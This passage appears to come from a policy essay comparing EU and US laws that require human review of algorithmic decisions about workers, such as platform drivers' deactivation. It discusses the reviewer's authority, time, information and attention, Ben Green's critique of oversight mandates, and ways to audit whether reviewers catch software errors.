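EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had written it into law, leaving out Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft.

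Germany's upper house of parliament, in one of the eight countries, asked the federal government for a bill in September (Eurofound, 2026). The Czech Republic expected the main provisions of its law to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

A directive binds governments, so a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law implementing it. In most of the EU, a driver who loses her account now still has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and the Amsterdam court's reading of "symbolic". Once national laws exist, data-protection authorities will be able to impose the GDPR's highest fines, up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, for breaches of the directive's rules on software.

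### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will apply to many of the same systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for hiring, promoting and dismissing workers, for monitoring their performance, and for assigning tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies without national laws to implement it.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the system's manufacturer and the employer that uses it. The manufacturer must build in the controls and information that Article 14 requires, and the employer must choose overseers who meet the requirements of Article 26. This division makes sense because an employer cannot give its overseers an explanation or a stop button that the manufacturer never built, but it also lets each company blame the other when oversight fails.

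The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a public camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 of the AI Act also mentions automation bias, which the Platform Work Directive does not, but the Act has no equivalent of the directive's protection from dismissal. A platform covered by both laws would have to meet both sets of duties once the AI Act's postponed duties start on 2 December 2027.

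### New York and California

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, both protected jobs and defined real review. As signed, it barred state agencies from using automated systems without continuing "meaningful human review" in decisions about public benefits or other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limits and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions.

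Separate provisions protected public employees. An agency's use of automation could not lead to dismissals, shorter hours or lower pay, or transfer employees' existing duties to a machine. Because job protection and human review had separate rules, agencies did not have to present every clerk they kept as a check on the software. The two aims can also support each other, because an agency that cannot dismiss its clerks has more people available to review cases carefully.

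An early 2025 amendment to the LOADinG Act put more emphasis on disclosure, including an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, and kept protections for employees. The 2024 definition therefore shows what a legislature can write, but it is a less reliable guide to what New York agencies must do now.

California's SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have covered private employers too. It would have barred them from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the software's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine that output and gather other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, work samples or witness interviews.

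Asking the reviewer to collect evidence is a useful way to address inattention. A reviewer who has to find and read a work sample cannot finish in 1.2 seconds, and the material she collects gives a court a record to inspect. But it is hard to prove that an employer relied "primarily" on the software's score, and an employer could avoid the requirement by saying the score was one consideration among several.

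Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected to its broad restrictions and to its notice requirements, which he thought would burden businesses even when their tools were harmless. Neither objection concerned having a person check the evidence before a dismissal. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, proposed that check again in 2026 in a new bill, SB 947.

The table compares what these laws provide for the reviewer.

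| Law | Authority | Time | Information | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the guidelines | Able to change the decision | No provision | Competence to judge the case | No provision |
| Platform Work Directive | Overseers can override and have protection from dismissal | "Sufficient" staff, with no minimum per case | Competence and training | No provision |
| EU AI Act | Able to override and stop the system | No provision, unless "support" includes it | Must understand the system's limits and output | Awareness of automation bias |
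| LOADinG Act, as signed in 2024 | Able to approve, deny or change decisions | No provision | Must understand the system's risks and limits | No provision |
| California SB 7 (vetoed) | Must review, with no stated power to overrule | No provision | Must gather evidence beyond the software's output | Only through the duty to gather evidence |

Some labour laws therefore do specify control, at least for authority. These laws also address information more carefully than the truck bills do. They are weakest on time and attention, which always cost the employer money.

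### Ben Green's objection

The researcher Ben Green doubts that better wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined the 41 policy documents mentioned earlier, which included laws, bills and official guidance on how governments use algorithms. The strictest called for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually required that the person could overrule the algorithm and understood how it worked.

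Green's main criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. He cites experiments in which people judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly, overrode it at the wrong times and often made less accurate decisions than the algorithm alone. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people more willing to accept its mistakes. On this evidence, a reviewer could have every power in the LOADinG Act's definition and still correct few errors.

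His other criticism is that when lawmakers believe in oversight that does not work, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who approved the output. This criticism extends Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone from the aftermath of a failure to the decision to buy the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question. If it proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would have to give evidence that people can do it. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

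Green's test applies to the new system but not to the one it replaces. Officials working without algorithms also make mistakes and treat people unfairly, and few agencies have had to prove otherwise. If an algorithm with a mediocre reviewer makes fewer errors than the present staff, a demanding burden of proof could keep the worse system in place. Green can answer that an algorithm may repeat one error across thousands of cases before anyone notices, as Michigan's unemployment system did. That risk justifies stricter proof for large systems that are hard to reverse, but it less clearly justifies it for a small trial.

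His survey also covers only governments. Delivery companies can adopt new software without a vote. The closest equivalent in the Platform Work Directive is the duty to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system, but this does not give them a veto.

### Whether stronger powers correct more errors

Supporters of detailed mandates can reply that a court or regulator can enforce a power that the law specifies. Nobody could have sued Uber for failing to provide a conscientious reviewer, but the drivers successfully argued that its reviewers did not meet a legal standard. The Amsterdam court also imposed something like Green's burden of proof, since it expected Uber to show that its employees made a difference.

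But it did so only after the drivers had lost their accounts, and for only three of them. The district court had accepted a mere description of the procedure. The regulator imposed its fine four years after the conduct had ended. Litigation can reveal that a reviewer is only nominal, but most workers cannot spend years proving it.

There is little evidence that formal powers produce better decisions, because researchers have seldom compared reviewers who have those powers with reviewers who lack them. In most recent experiments, all participants have authority and researchers measure how they use it. The programmers in the 2026 study of coding agents could change anything the agent had written, but at first they fixed only 28 percent of its silent defects. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany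 and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals could reject the advice, but they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

An older field study is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were more likely to depart from the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had other evidence to check the score against.

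These results probably differ more because of the information reviewers had than because of their authority. A reviewer who sees little beyond the software's recommendation has no good basis for rejecting it, even if the law allows her to. This supports SB 7's requirement to gather other evidence and the Amsterdam court's interest in whether Uber had spoken to the drivers. It also suggests that a law granting only the power to override will achieve less than its supporters hope.

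A regulator could find out whether a company's reviewers catch its software's mistakes, but how often they overrule the software is a misleading measure. Suppose software accuses 1,000 drivers of fraud, 100 of them wrongly. One team of reviewers clears 50 drivers, all innocent, while another clears 50 at random, about 5 of whom are innocent. Both teams overrule the software 5 percent of the time. If courts treated that rate as proof of meaningful review, a company could satisfy them by having its reviewers clear 5 percent of drivers at random.

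A better method would be to test reviewers on cases whose correct answer is already known. An auditor could add 100 false accusations to the queue, modelled on real accusations that later evidence had disproved, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 40, their true rejection rate would probably lie between 31 and 50 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from a nominal one. The auditor would also need to add some well-founded accusations, because a reviewer who clears everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. None of the laws in the table requires such a test, although the evaluation that the directive requires every two years would be a natural place for it.
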